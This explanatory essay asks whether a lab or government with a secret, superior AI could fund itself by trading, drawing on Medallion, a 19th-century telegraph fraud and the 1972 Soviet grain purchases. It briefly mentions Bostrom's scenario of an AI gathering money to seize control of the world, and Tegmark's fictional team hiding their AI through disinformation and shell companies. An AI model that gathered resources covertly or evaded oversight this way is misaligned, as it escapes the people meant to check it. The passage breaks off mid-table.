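# Financial markets as a covert revenue source for an actor with superior AI

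## The case for trading in secret, and what would have to stay hidden

A laboratory or government that builds an AI system far ahead of everyone else's can earn money by selling access to it, as AI companies do today, or by keeping it private and using its forecasts to trade shares, bonds, currencies and other assets. Selling access reveals that the system exists, but trading might not, which is why people who write about advanced AI often discuss financial markets as a way to pay for a secret lead.

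Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI and business, argued in a March 2026 social media post that financial markets would be, "almost by definition", the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI. The first laboratory to build one, he wrote, "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He added: "Beats charging for API access", which means charging customers to connect to the model. The quotations come from gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article that reproduces the post. Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* reports the same claim.

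The post is about fifty words long and contains no numbers. "By definition" presumably means that a market price is a kind of public forecast, so a system that forecasts better than everyone else will detect when the price is wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow by definition that the profits would be large, that they would exceed what customers would pay, or that nobody would notice them.

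The idea has been tried before in a modest form, and quite openly, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A profile in Fortune describes him raising money from investors including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla for FatKat, a hedge fund (a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions) based on pattern recognition. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is more general. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the book's sixth chapter, lists "economic productivity" among the abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world, because it would bring in money to spend on that goal. There the AI itself keeps the secret, whereas in Mollick's version its owners do.

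The most detailed treatment is fictional, and its characters decide against trading. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company that secretly builds a self-improving AI. The team first earns money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. It doubles its money every eight hours until it reaches about a million dollars a day, the most it can earn there without drawing attention. The team's first thought for what to do next is the stock market, since nearly all its members have turned down hedge fund jobs. They reject the idea, partly because new rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) have narrowed their options, and partly because they expect far better returns from selling their own products than from investing in other people's companies. They also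 consider hacking into companies for inside information and betting on it, but decide that the profit isn't worth the attention.

Tegmark made up the returns, so they aren't evidence, but he is right to compare trading with the next best use of the same AI. Trading has to beat that alternative, and the Omegas think it wouldn't.

The story also shows that selling products makes secrecy harder to keep. After three months, the Omegas' media company takes in more than $100 million a day, and outsiders have begun to speculate that it has strong AI, so the team is running a disinformation campaign to mislead them. Viewers can wonder how a film was made so cheaply, whereas a purchase of ten thousand shares looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. This is the best point in Mollick's favour, though he doesn't make it in the post.

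### How a forecast becomes a profit

Suppose a share costs $100 today because other traders think it is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90 in a month. An AI system forecasts a 60% chance of the higher price. On that forecast, the share will be worth 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102 on average, so someone who buys at $100 expects to gain $2, or 2% (200 basis points, each a hundredth of one percent). The average gain is zero on the other traders' odds, so the whole 2% is edge, meaning profit beyond what the risk would earn by itself.

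Buying 10,000 shares costs $1 million and earns $20,000 on average, but loses $100,000 four times out of ten. The Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of whether a gain is worth its risk, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. If we ignore interest, the ratio for this one trade is about 0.2, which is poor. But the ratio grows with the square root of the number of independent bets, so a hundred equally good bets on unrelated shares would raise it to about 2, which is very good. A system that is slightly right about thousands of things can therefore be better at making money than one with a single excellent insight.

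The trader's own buying gets in the way. Sellers raise their prices when they see heavy demand, and the resulting movement against the trader is price impact. Say, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every 10,000 shares bought add 50 cents to the average price paid. (The real relationship isn't a straight line, as a later section explains.) The expected profit then looks like this:

| Shares bought | Average price paid | Expected gain per share | Expected profit |
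|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100.50 | $1.50 | $15,000 |
| 20,000 | $101.00 | $1.00 | $20,000 |
| 30,000 | $101.50 | $0.50 | $15,000 |
| 40,000 | $102.00 | $0.00 | $0 |

The strategy's capacity, the amount it can trade before price impact eliminates its edge, is 40,000 shares, or about $4 million. The most profitable trade is half that size. A trader with a billion dollars and this one forecast would still make only $20,000.

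To limit the impact, a trader might split the 20,000-share purchase (the metaorder) into 200 orders of 100 shares and spread them over a day. If 200,000 shares change hands that day, the trader's participation rate is 10%. Splitting also helps hide the purchase, because small orders blend in with everybody else's.

Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, can increase the profit from a small edge, but it also increases the losses. A trader who puts up $1 million and borrows $9 million has ten times leverage and loses everything if the price falls 10%, which happens 40% of the time in the example above. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for the bet size that makes money grow fastest over many bets, gives two times leverage for these odds, ignoring price impact and interest. At four times leverage, the trader's money slowly shrinks over a long run of bets, even though each bet has a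 positive expected profit.

People can trade badly even when they know the news in advance. Hindustan Times' *Why macro trading is hard* describes a 2023 experiment in which the investment firm Elm Wealth gave 118 volunteers, most of them graduate students of finance, $50 each to trade with. For each of 15 trading days between 2008 and 2022, the players saw a *Wall Street Journal* front page reporting that day's news, with the price moves blacked out. They could then bet on that day's moves in American shares and 30-year government bonds, with leverage of up to 50 times. The players finished with $51.62 on average, but about half of them lost money and one in six went bust.

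Elm Wealth repeated the game with four AI models, giving each one ten runs and an imaginary $1 million (*Do AIs Make Good Traders?*, 2026). Claude finished with $2.6 million on average and ChatGPT with $1.5 million, while Grok lost a little and Gemini lost half. Claude got the direction right about 61% of the time and used average leverage of nearly 11 times on shares. With that much leverage, a move of just over 9% against it wipes out the account, and American shares have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

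I wouldn't read this as proof that a superhuman system would fail.

Sizing a bet is mostly mathematics, so a superior AI should be able to do it. But knowing the news and making money from it are separate skills, and Mollick conflates them in using the phrase "by definition".

### Who is on the other side, and why so few people win

Every purchase needs a seller. Would-be traders rarely ask the question posed in an article on the website of the broker Interactive Brokers: "Why would anyone lose money on the other side of this trade?" A trader who can't answer it probably doesn't have an edge.

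Often the other party to a trade isn't trying to profit from it. A pension fund sells shares because it has pensions to pay, and an exporter swaps dollars for yen because it has workers to pay in Japan. Economists call them noise traders because their orders carry no information about what the asset is worth. An informed trader acts on knowledge or a forecast that the price doesn't yet reflect. It makes money at the noise traders' expense and hides its orders among theirs.

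Informed traders and noise traders usually trade through a market maker, a firm that is always ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The market maker loses money to informed traders and earns it back from noise traders through the gap between the two prices. Since it can't tell which traders are informed, it treats a run of buying as a possible sign of good news and raises its prices. This is one source of the price impact in the example, and it means a trader with a better forecast reveals part of that forecast with every order.

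Other professionals are competing for the same money. Investors together own the whole market, so before fees they collectively earn the market's return, and one investor can beat it only if another falls short. Fees then push the average professional below it. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* notes that most actively managed funds lag the broad market, and AI models in public trading contests have mostly done no better.

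Beating the market doesn't prove that a trader has an edge. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test in which researchers at Tsinghua University had ten AI models trade Chinese shares, after removing details that would let a model recognise a company and remember its history. The best portfolio, run by Qwen 3.6 Plus, returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the market index. But after the researchers subtracted the part of each return that came from ordinary exposures, such as holding a type of share that happened to do well, only Claude Opus 4.7 had any stock-picking profit left, and it was 0.2%. An outsider therefore can't tell from a fund's high return alone whether it has a secret advantage.

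The classic explanation for all this losing is the efficient markets hypothesis, which the Chicago economist Eugene Fama set out in a 1970 review. On this view, prices already reflect the available information because anyone who learns something new trades on it at once. *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis (EMH)*, a newsletter article, objects that plenty of investors have beaten the market consistently. The usual example is the Medallion Fund, which has its own section below.

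Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed that the efficient-market hypothesis can't be exactly true if information costs money to gather. If prices reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, because everyone else could read the results off the price for free. People would stop doing research, and prices would stop reflecting it. That situation couldn't last either, because a single trader who did research could then make a lot of money.

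Their model makes this precise. A share's eventual value is u = θ + ε, where θ is a part that any trader can learn by paying a cost c, and ε is a part that nobody can learn. The number of shares on offer varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or may only mean that shares are scarce. Traders keep paying for research until those who pay and those who don't are equally well off. As long as there are some of each, that happens when

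e^(2ac) = Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ)

where a is the traders' aversion to risk. The right-hand side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with that of someone who has paid to learn θ. When research is expensive the price can stay quite uninformative, and when research gets cheaper the price gives more away. The market is wrong by just enough to pay for the research.

A secret AI would break two of the model's assumptions. First, its research might cost less than everyone else's. In the model, that advantage is limited: a trader who gets θ for free but is otherwise like the rest comes out ahead by exactly c, the amount the others pay. Second, a superhuman forecaster could presumably learn some of ε, which no human analyst can learn at any price. This would be the larger gain, and the model sets no such limit on its value. Nobody knows how much of ε is predictable in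 principle, but some of it surely isn't, because it depends on accidents that haven't happened yet.

### Two kinds of edge

An actor with a secret lead in AI could know more than the market in two ways, which people discussing Mollick's idea tend to confuse.

One possible edge is better forecasting from public data. The AI reads the same company accounts, news and price histories as everyone else and draws better conclusions. This works across thousands of assets and can go on for years, as a good Sharpe ratio requires. Its weakness is that rivals who build similar models will find the same trades, and the profit will shrink. Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, describes how traders with the same data and statistical tools reach the same correct judgements and so hold the same positions. In the "Quant Quake" of August 2007, some funds began selling and the others, which held similar positions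 with borrowed money, had to sell too. A laboratory one year ahead of its rivals might keep this edge for roughly a year, perhaps less.

The other is knowledge of the actor's own unreleased AI. Suppose a laboratory knows that its next model can do most of the work of a call centre. It could sell short companies that run call centres, by borrowing their shares, selling them, and buying them back later at what it hopes is a lower price. It could also buy shares in the firms that supply its chips and electricity. These trades rely on the laboratory's knowledge of its own plans, so it would not need to be good at forecasting markets in general.

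But this knowledge yields few bets, and they mostly rise or fall together. A trader can also easily predict an event correctly but misjudge its effect on prices. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. A trader who knew the result beforehand would have done very well betting against the pound, which fell from $1.50 to under $1.30 in two weeks. But the FTSE 250, an index of mostly domestic British companies, fell for two trading days and then rose for a couple of years. A superhuman AI's effect on a chipmaker's share price is also hard to predict, because the AI needs the company's chips but might learn to design its own.

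Mollick's advice to "keep it quiet for as long as they could" suits a laboratory that uses its AI to forecast better than everyone else from public data, because a company's earnings come out on schedule whether or not anyone knows about the AI. It is poor advice for a laboratory that is betting on its own announcement. A bet on the effects of one's own AI pays off only when the price moves, and the price moves when other people find out about the AI or feel its effects. The laboratory therefore has to end the secret, or wait for it to leak, in order to collect.

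The law may also treat the two differently, because insider trading rules depend on where the information came from and what duties the trader owes. The section on market surveillance covers this.

### What would have to stay hidden

"Keeping it quiet" covers at least five separate things, and different people are in a position to see each of them.

| What to hide | Who is best placed to see it | What gives it away |
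|---|---|---|
| The method | Rivals | Staff who change jobs; trading patterns that others can copy |
| The orders | Brokers, exchanges, market makers | The size, timing and direction of trades |
| The owner | Regulators, and brokers when they open an account | Identity checks and disclosure filings |
| The profits | Tax authorities, auditors | Tax returns and company accounts |
| The use of the money | Suppliers | Purchases of chips, electricity and buildings |

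An actor can lose some of these secrets and keep the rest. The Medallion fund's profits are famous, for example, but its method is still unknown. A broker may see every order a client places without knowing why. A careful trader uses several brokers so that none of them sees a whole metaorder.

The owner's identity is probably the most important thing to hide in Mollick's scenario. When an unknown fund does well, people assume skill or luck. But if they learn that an AI laboratory owns it, they can guess the method without seeing any code, and rivals find out that the laboratory's system works, which is what it wanted to hide.

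Spending is hard to hide because a laboratory that wants the money for AI research will buy large amounts of computing equipment, and the seller will know. Tegmark's Omegas set up shell companies to build "green data centers" whose staff don't know what the computers are doing. A real laboratory that already spends billions on chips could hide its spending more easily, since a somewhat larger order would need less explaining.

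Much of this concealment is legal. No general rule requires traders to publish their methods, and large funds routinely split up their orders. But brokers have to check who their clients are, and traders have to report their profits to the tax authority. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose the stake publicly, and investment managers with more than $100 million in listed American shares have to file a list of them every quarter. That list leaves out short positions and covers only what the manager held on the last day of the quarter, so a fast trader can comply while revealing very little.

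The Omegas open thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts in the names of people who don't exist. Opening a brokerage account that way would be fraud, however honest the forecasts behind the trades. A laboratory that stays within the law can therefore hide from its rivals and the public, but some government agencies will each have some information about its trading. It is less certain whether they would combine that information and work out what the laboratory was doing. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies automated trading, told the Future of Life Institute that agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, are "really outgunned as far as the technology goes" when it comes to catching market manipulation. An agency looking for manipulation can at least search for a forbidden pattern, whereas a trader who simply forecasts well may break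 no rule.

A government with a secret lead in AI would have little to fear from its own tax office or regulator, and it could order domestic brokers to keep quiet. But the largest markets are in a handful of countries, and a government trading in another country's market would have to deal with foreign brokers and regulators, who may look closely at a state-owned account whose trades succeed unusually often.

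## Two older secret advantages: the French telegraph and the Soviet grain purchases

Two bankers in Bordeaux in the 1830s and the Soviet government in the summer of 1972 each knew which way a price was likely to move before the people they traded with did. The bankers used this knowledge to trade at a profit, and the Soviet government used it to buy wheat cheaply.

### The Blanc brothers and the telegraph

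François and Joseph Blanc (some accounts call the second brother Louis) traded French government bonds in Bordeaux, but the main market for the bonds was in Paris. Bordeaux prices followed Paris prices once the mail brought the news (The Vintage News, 2018). *the first telecom scam* (2025), a blog post, puts the usual delay at about four days. Anyone in Bordeaux who learned the Paris price sooner could buy before a rise and sell before a fall.

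The French state already had a much faster way to send news, a telegraph that worked by sight. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, describes a chain of stations 8 to 10 kilometres apart, on hills, towers and church belfries. Each had a long bar on top with a shorter arm hinged at either end. The operator watched the previous station through a telescope, set his station's arms to match, and checked that the next station had copied the signal. The arms had 92 positions for text. A word or phrase took two signals, the first for a page in a codebook and the second for a line on that page, so a codebook had 92 × 92 = 8,464 entries.

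Setting a signal took about 20 seconds, and each station on the way added about half a second. Tours, where the Blancs found their operator, is about 350 kilometres from Bordeaux, or about forty stations. A single signal could therefore travel from Tours to Bordeaux in about 40 seconds in clear weather.

Only the government could use the telegraph, and it knew that slow news tempted speculators. It sent the national lottery results by telegraph because, in towns still waiting for them, local speculators went on taking bets after the official office had closed. The Blancs got into the system by bribery, and their scheme worked like this:

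1. An accomplice in Paris watched the bond market. When the market met certain conditions, he sent a package by fast coach to a telegraph operator in Tours.
2. The operator waited for an ordinary government message to come down the line and slipped in a false signal, which showed whether Paris had gone up or down.
3. He then sent the signal for "ignore the last one". Field lists a signal of this kind among the service codes of the early telegraph.
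4. The operators further south copied both signals, as they copied everything else.
5. Near Bordeaux, another accomplice watched the arms through a telescope and passed the news to the brothers. The official who decoded the message left out the cancelled signal, so the text he delivered was correct.

A bribed operator in Paris would have saved the brothers most of another day or more, but the coach ride took their news to Tours, just past a station where, according to *the first telecom scam*, staff logged and verified every message. Field says that only certain "divisional" stations, such as the one at Orléans, decoded messages and encoded them again. A clerk there would have removed any error introduced further north, including the one that carried the brothers' news.

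The state's precaution of keeping the codebooks secret from its operators also helped the brothers, because an operator who saw a false signal couldn't tell that it was nonsense. The brothers needed only one mistake in an otherwise normal message, since a signal with 92 possible positions can carry about 6.5 bits of information (log₂ 92) and "up" or "down" takes a single bit.

*Chappe telegraph*, an encyclopedia article, says the scheme ran from 1834 to 1836. Field puts the scandal in 1834, when the government closed a private telegraph line that carried Paris prices to Rouen. But the courts were still dealing with the Blancs in early 1837, so 1836 is more likely.

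The scheme is usually said to have ended after the operator in Tours fell ill in 1836 and told a friend about it, hoping the friend would take his place. The authorities found out and put the brothers on trial. The brothers went unpunished because they hadn't broken any existing law, according to Parisian Fields' *The Rise and Fall of the Visual Telegraph* (2017). In 1837 France passed a law that gave the state a monopoly on telegraphy.

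How much the brothers earned is unclear. *The first telecom scam* mentions millions, but as a sum they could hope to make rather than a total from anyone's accounts.

Of the five things a secret trader might want to hide, the Blancs hid only the method. They apparently traded as themselves, in a market where other dealers could see them buying and selling. The method stayed secret for two years even though at least three accomplices knew part of it and any of them could have ended the scheme by talking, as one eventually did. As far as the accounts show, nobody worked out the method from the brothers' trades.

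The advantage would have disappeared in any case once ordinary traders could get the news as fast. Field gives market prices as an example of information worth far more to the first person who has it than to society once everyone has it. In 1840 a Philadelphia broker set up his own optical line to New York to carry stock prices and lottery results. Morse's electric telegraph put him out of business five years later.

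### How the Soviet Union bought a quarter of the American wheat crop

The Soviet government's advantage was knowing how much grain it needed. Earl Butz, the American Secretary of Agriculture, told Congress in September 1972 that the Soviet winter crop had frozen under thin snow and that a hot, dry summer had followed. The government had also promised its people 25% more protein within five years, which meant importing grain and oilseeds. *Sale of Wheat to Russia* (1972), the House Committee on Agriculture's record of the hearing, shows that the bad harvest was no secret. Senior American officials had heard about coming problems in December 1971, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Graham Purcell, but they didn't know how much the Soviets meant to buy.

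A Soviet delegation arrived in the United States in late June 1972. One group negotiated with the government for credit while the other talked privately to grain companies. The first sale followed on July 5. Three days later President Nixon announced the credit agreement, under which the Soviet Union could borrow up to $750 million over three years and had to buy at least $200 million of American grain in the first year. The $200 million minimum was the only official figure available for the size of the purchases, but by the end of August the Soviets had contracted for about $700 million of wheat alone.

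The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, later listed the sellers in GAO's *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*. A bushel of wheat weighs about 27 kilograms, so the amounts in tonnes are as follows:

| Company | Million bushels | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Grain | 196.6 | 5.4 |
| Louis Dreyfus | 82.7 | 2.3 |
| Cargill | 73.5 | 2.0 |
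| Cook Industries | 33.1 | 0.9 |
| Bunge | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| Garnac | 20.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 428.1 | 11.7 |

The total was more than a quarter of that year's American wheat crop. Only Exportkhleb, the Soviet trading agency, could add up all the contracts, because each company knew only about its own and no rule required it to report them to the Department of Agriculture.

GAO's findings suggest that the grain companies didn't know the Soviet purchases were coming. Many people suspected that they did, and Clarence Palmby, who had gone to Moscow with Butz in April as an assistant secretary of agriculture, was a vice president of Continental Grain by the time of the hearing. But a company that knew would have bought wheat before selling it to the Soviets. On July 4, the day before the first sale, the five companies that opened their books had together promised to deliver about 6.5 million bushels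 more of the main type of wheat than they had bought. They then sold the Soviets wheat they didn't have, at a fixed price, and had to buy it in a rising market.

Their results fit this explanation. Two of the five companies told GAO that they had made 2 cents and 0.3 cents a bushel on the Soviet sales, and the other three reported losing between 0.9 and 1.9 cents. The companies regarded about 1.6 cents as a reasonable profit. The evidence is incomplete, because GAO had no legal right to see the companies' records and Louis Dreyfus refused to show its records. GAO also had to take the companies' word that their foreign affiliates hadn't built up large holdings. Still, it would be odd for a company with inside information to lose money on the deal.

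### Who paid for the price impact

Buying this much wheat raised the American price, but for the first month the American government, not the buyer, paid nearly all of the increase.

Since 1949 the government had subsidised wheat exports, because farm policy kept American prices above the world price. The Department of Agriculture aimed for an export price of about $1.63 a bushel and announced a subsidy each day to cover the difference. An exporter phoned the department, registered a quantity, and collected that day's subsidy once it could prove that it had shipped the wheat. If the American price rose by 10 cents, the subsidy rose by about 10 cents too, and the foreign buyer barely noticed. GAO's daily figures for 1972 show how this went:

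| Date | American price at the port | Subsidy | Price after subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 3 | $1.68 | $0.05 | $1.63 |
| July 31 | $1.80 | $0.16 | $1.64 |
| August 4 | $1.95 | $0.31 | $1.64 |
| August 24 | $2.12 | $0.38 | $1.74 |
| September 21 | $2.40 | $0.14 | $2.26 |
| September 22 | $2.44 | none | $2.44 |

Between July 3 and August 4, the American price rose by 27 cents and the export price by less than one cent. The Soviets paid an average of $1.61 a bushel for the wheat that GAO examined, slightly below the official target. Exporters were used to selling below the target and making up the difference by registering for the subsidy on days when it was high.

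The department had budgeted $67 million for export subsidies that year but spent about $316 million. Roughly $156 million of this subsidized sales to other countries, which leaves about $160 million for the Soviet wheat, or 37 cents a bushel.

The secret saved the Soviet Union money on wheat it needed, but earned no trading revenue. If the Soviets had paid the September 22 price for all of it, the bill would have been around $350 million higher. This is a generous estimate of the savings, because other countries were also buying heavily by September and the Soviets might have bought less at that price, but it gives an idea of the scale. Such savings are also limited, because a state can't save more on grain than it would otherwise have spent on it.

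A speculator with the same knowledge would probably have used futures, which are contracts to buy or sell wheat at a set price on a later date, and taken the profit in cash. That would have been harder to hide, because traders with large futures positions already had to report them to the Commodity Exchange Authority, the Department of Agriculture agency that supervised those markets.

### Did the secrecy matter?

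The price of American wheat kept rising long after the Soviets had finished buying. Farmers received $1.51 a bushel in August 1972 and $4.45 a year later. Newspapers called the sale "the great grain robbery", and GAO's *Russian wheat sales and weaknesses in Agriculture's management of wheat export subsidy* (1973) criticised the Department of Agriculture for keeping the export price low for too long. It also argued that a state monopoly that knows its own plans has an advantage over separate sellers who each know only part of them.

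Clifton Luttrell, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thought that much of this was hindsight. The United States began the season with 865 million bushels in store and expected to harvest another 1,551 million, while it normally used and exported about 1,516 million a year. That left about 900 million bushels to spare, and the government had already spent heavily for two decades to get rid of surplus wheat. Traders didn't see the price rise coming either, as Luttrell points out in *The Russian Wheat Deal* (1973). In mid-August 1972, when the Soviet buying was already affecting prices, they were selling wheat for delivery the next May at $1.85 a bushel, but by that May wheat cost $2.71. Poor harvests in other countries had pushed up demand, and Peru's output of fish meal, an important animal feed, had fallen sharply.

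Luttrell is right that the Soviets didn't cause all of the later increase and can't have foreseen most of it. He is less convincing about the subsidy. The department let the export price rise on August 7, and on August 25 it told exporters to stop relying on the old target. So officials did cut the subsidy once they could see that demand was strong, and they would probably have cut it earlier if they had known the total in July. Even then, they offered a generous special subsidy of 47 cents for one week on contracts signed before August 24, and twenty companies used it to register 280 million bushels.

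The Soviets hid the size of their orders for about a month. They made no secret of who was buying or what the grain was for, and they needed no clever method. Their purchases revealed the size of the orders, because the exporters had to go into the market to buy the grain they had promised. The American price rose from $1.81 on August 2 to $2.05 on August 7, which suggests that traders had realised by then that something very large was happening.

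### The reporting rules that followed

The government already had some of the warning signs. Large grain traders filed weekly reports with the Commodity Exchange Authority on the wheat they owned and the sales they had agreed, and they also reported their futures positions. The officials who set the export subsidy worked in the same department but didn't receive these reports. The assistant secretary responsible told GAO that he had only recently discovered they existed. He began getting them around July 1973, a year too late to help with the Soviet purchases.

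The reports didn't separate exports from domestic sales, and a weekly report may be too slow when a buyer signs several contracts in a few days. GAO nevertheless concluded that anyone who had compared the reports properly would have noticed unusually large sales.

In August 1973, Congress required exporters to report their export commitments to the Department of Agriculture every week, starting that October, so that officials could anticipate shortages and estimate foreign demand. The subsidy remained suspended, although GAO (1976) noted that the department could still bring it back.

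Officials couldn't get a reliable total from the new reports. In November, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1973) pointed out that exporters could sell to their own subsidiaries abroad and could fill orders with grain from other countries. If a company reported a sale to its own foreign branch, officials still wouldn't know who would end up with the wheat. The Soviet Union bought American grain again in 1974 and 1975. GAO reviewed those purchases and the reporting system, and found that US arrangements for food exports still needed "fundamental improvements", according to the summary in LegiStorm's *Issues Surrounding the Management of Agricultural Exports* (1977).

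## The Medallion Fund: profits known, method hidden

The Medallion Fund is a hedge fund that trades on forecasts from computer models. Its owner, Renaissance Technologies, employs about 300 people, most of them on Long Island. By 2019 the fund had earned $100 billion in trading profits, according to The Economist's *How Jim Simons became the most successful investor of all time*. The AI laboratory DeepMind later hoped to rival the fund.

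Of all funds, Medallion is the closest to what Mollick has in mind. A small group owns a better forecasting system than anyone else's and trades with it instead of selling it. The difference is that the whole industry knows about Medallion, though its rivals still can't copy it.

### How Renaissance built it

Jim Simons, the founder, was a mathematician who had broken codes for the American government. Gilbert and Rosenthal, who host the business podcast Acquired, trace the fund's approach to a 1964 paper by Simons and other code-breakers. The code-breakers proposed treating prices like an intercepted message and looking for statistical patterns, without needing to know what caused them.

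Simons left his university in 1977 to trade, at first mostly on human judgement. His colleague James Ax then developed models for trading futures. One rule was to sell a contract that opened far above the previous day's close and buy one that opened far below it. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) describes what happened after the two men started Medallion in 1988. By April 1989 the fund had lost about 30% from its peak. Ax wanted to carry on because his models allowed for a loss of that size, but Simons wanted to stop and find out what had gone wrong. Ax left, and other mathematicians spent six months rebuilding the system around shorter-term trades. The fund made 55.9% after fees in 1990.

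Medallion took longer to succeed at trading shares. In 1993 Simons hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer from IBM, where they had used statistics to translate languages and recognise speech. They needed four years to get the share-trading system to work, according to a former colleague cited in Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*. The Economist reports that part of the trouble, for months, was that Mercer had typed in a fixed value for the S&P 500, the main American share index, instead of having the program use the current one. The error was in one of the program's half a million lines of code. Shares now bring in most of Medallion's profits.

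### What outsiders know about the method

Renaissance looks for signals, which are patterns in data that indicate a price is slightly more likely to rise or fall. At a conference in 2013, Brown gave the example that the French market is a little less likely to go up when Paris is cloudy. The firm made little money from this signal because it was right only slightly more than half the time. But Brown said other traders would long ago have used up any strong signal that made obvious sense, so Renaissance collects many weak ones. At the time, it had about 90 researchers with doctorates and 10,000 processors searching for them.

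When the researchers find a signal, they check whether the existing system already contains it in some other form, then decide how much weight to give it. This single system combines dozens of strategies and holds thousands of positions at once. Bloomberg's source says a position can last anywhere from seconds to months.

The researchers also study how much the fund's own orders move prices, and they check that each of the system's trades went as planned. This work matters because the fund's edge is so small that slightly higher trading costs would erase it.

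Insiders told Gregory Zuckerman, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about the firm, that Renaissance tries to trade a pattern "to capacity", meaning it keeps buying until the price has moved so far that rivals can no longer see the pattern in the data. Moving the price is normally a cost to the trader, but here it helps hide the method.

Hiding a signal this way reduces profit. In the example in the first section, the trader earned the most by buying 20,000 shares and nothing by buying 40,000, the full capacity. Renaissance presumably trades more than the most profitable amount but less than the full capacity, giving up some profit today so that the signal lasts longer.

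### The record

Zuckerman's book, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), made Medallion's yearly returns public. They averaged 66% before fees from 1988 to 2018, and no year showed a loss. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor in Los Angeles, was "dumbfounded" and wrote a short paper about them. Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, reports how much $100 would have become over those 31 years on Cornell's count:

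| Where the $100 went in 1988 | Value at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|
| The American stock market | $1,910 |
| Shares in the months when they did better, Treasury bills in the rest | $331,288 |
| Medallion, before fees | $398,723,873 |

The middle row describes someone who predicts the market perfectly every month. That person makes 372 decisions in 31 years, all about the same thing and without borrowed money. Medallion beats that person by a factor of more than a thousand because it makes millions of decisions about thousands of things and borrows heavily.

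The growth from $100 to $398.7 million is hypothetical. It ignores fees and assumes that an investor could leave all profits in the fund, which pays most of them out. The compound growth rate is about 63% a year, while the 66% figure is a simple average of the yearly returns.

Bloomberg reports that Medallion lost 4.1% in 1989. If that figure is after fees, the claim that the fund never had a losing year could still be true of returns before fees, because a 5% management fee turns a 0.9% gain into a 4.1% loss.

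Medallion's fees are also unusually high. The fund takes up to 5% of its investors' money each year and then up to 44% of the profits, compared with 2% and 20% at a typical hedge fund. In *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, Rekenthaler (2017) applies these fees to the fund's average gross return of 71.8% for 1994 to 2014. The 5% fee reduces the return to 66.8%, and the 44% fee then reduces it to 37.4%.

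Nearly all of Medallion's investors now work for Renaissance, so the fees mostly move money from the staff as investors to the staff as owners. A laboratory trading its own money would pay no fees, so Medallion's gross return, minus the cost of wages and computers, is a better guide than its net return to what the laboratory could earn.

### The arithmetic of small edges

According to Zuckerman, Mercer told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades, adding that "you can make billions that way."

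Suppose each trade is an even-money bet that wins or loses one dollar. The average gain is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 dollars, or one and a half cents. The standard deviation, which measures how far results tend to stray from the average, is almost exactly one dollar, so a single bet is hardly better than a coin toss.

Over N independent bets, the expected gain grows in proportion to N, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of N. The ratio between them is therefore 0.015 × √N:

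| Number of bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Ratio | Chance of losing money overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.015 | $1 | 0.015 | 49% |
| 100 | $1.50 | $10 | 0.15 | about 44% |
| 10,000 | $150 | $100 | 1.5 | about 7% |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $1,000 | 15 | practically none |

If the trader makes 10,000 such bets in a year, the ratio of 1.5 is roughly the year's Sharpe ratio. A casino makes money in the same way, losing many individual bets but being very unlikely to lose money over a whole year.

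Trading costs can easily wipe out such a small edge. If a typical trade gains or loses 1% of the money in it, the average profit is 0.015 × 1%, or 1.5 basis points. On a $50 share, that is three quarters of a cent. If the market maker's two prices are one cent apart, a trader who buys at the higher price and sells at the lower one loses more than that average profit. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that Renaissance's execution must be "stellar". Cornell found the returns even more remarkable because they are measured after trading costs.

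Mercer's figure probably doesn't fully explain Medallion's returns. Teitelbaum writes that the fund turned over its holdings dozens of times a year, and Bloomberg puts the leverage of its share trading at four to five times. With 50 turnovers a year and five times leverage, a 66% return requires an average profit of about 0.26% on each position. If the fund won only 50.75% of the time, and its wins and losses were the same size, the typical gain or loss would have to be almost 18%. Few shares move that much in a week. So either Medallion wins more on its good trades than it loses on its bad ones, or it borrowed more than Bloomberg says, or Mercer was counting something smaller than a whole position. His remark may also be wrong, since it reached the public third-hand.

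### Why the bets have to be independent

The table assumes that each bet's result is independent of the others. The results of real trades are rarely independent, because a shock such as a rise in interest rates moves thousands of prices at once.

The strength of the connection between two bets is their correlation, ρ. It is 0 if they have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always win or lose together. When every pair of bets has the same correlation, the ratio becomes

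0.015 × √( N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) )

With 10,000 bets, this gives:

| Correlation between each pair of bets | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 |

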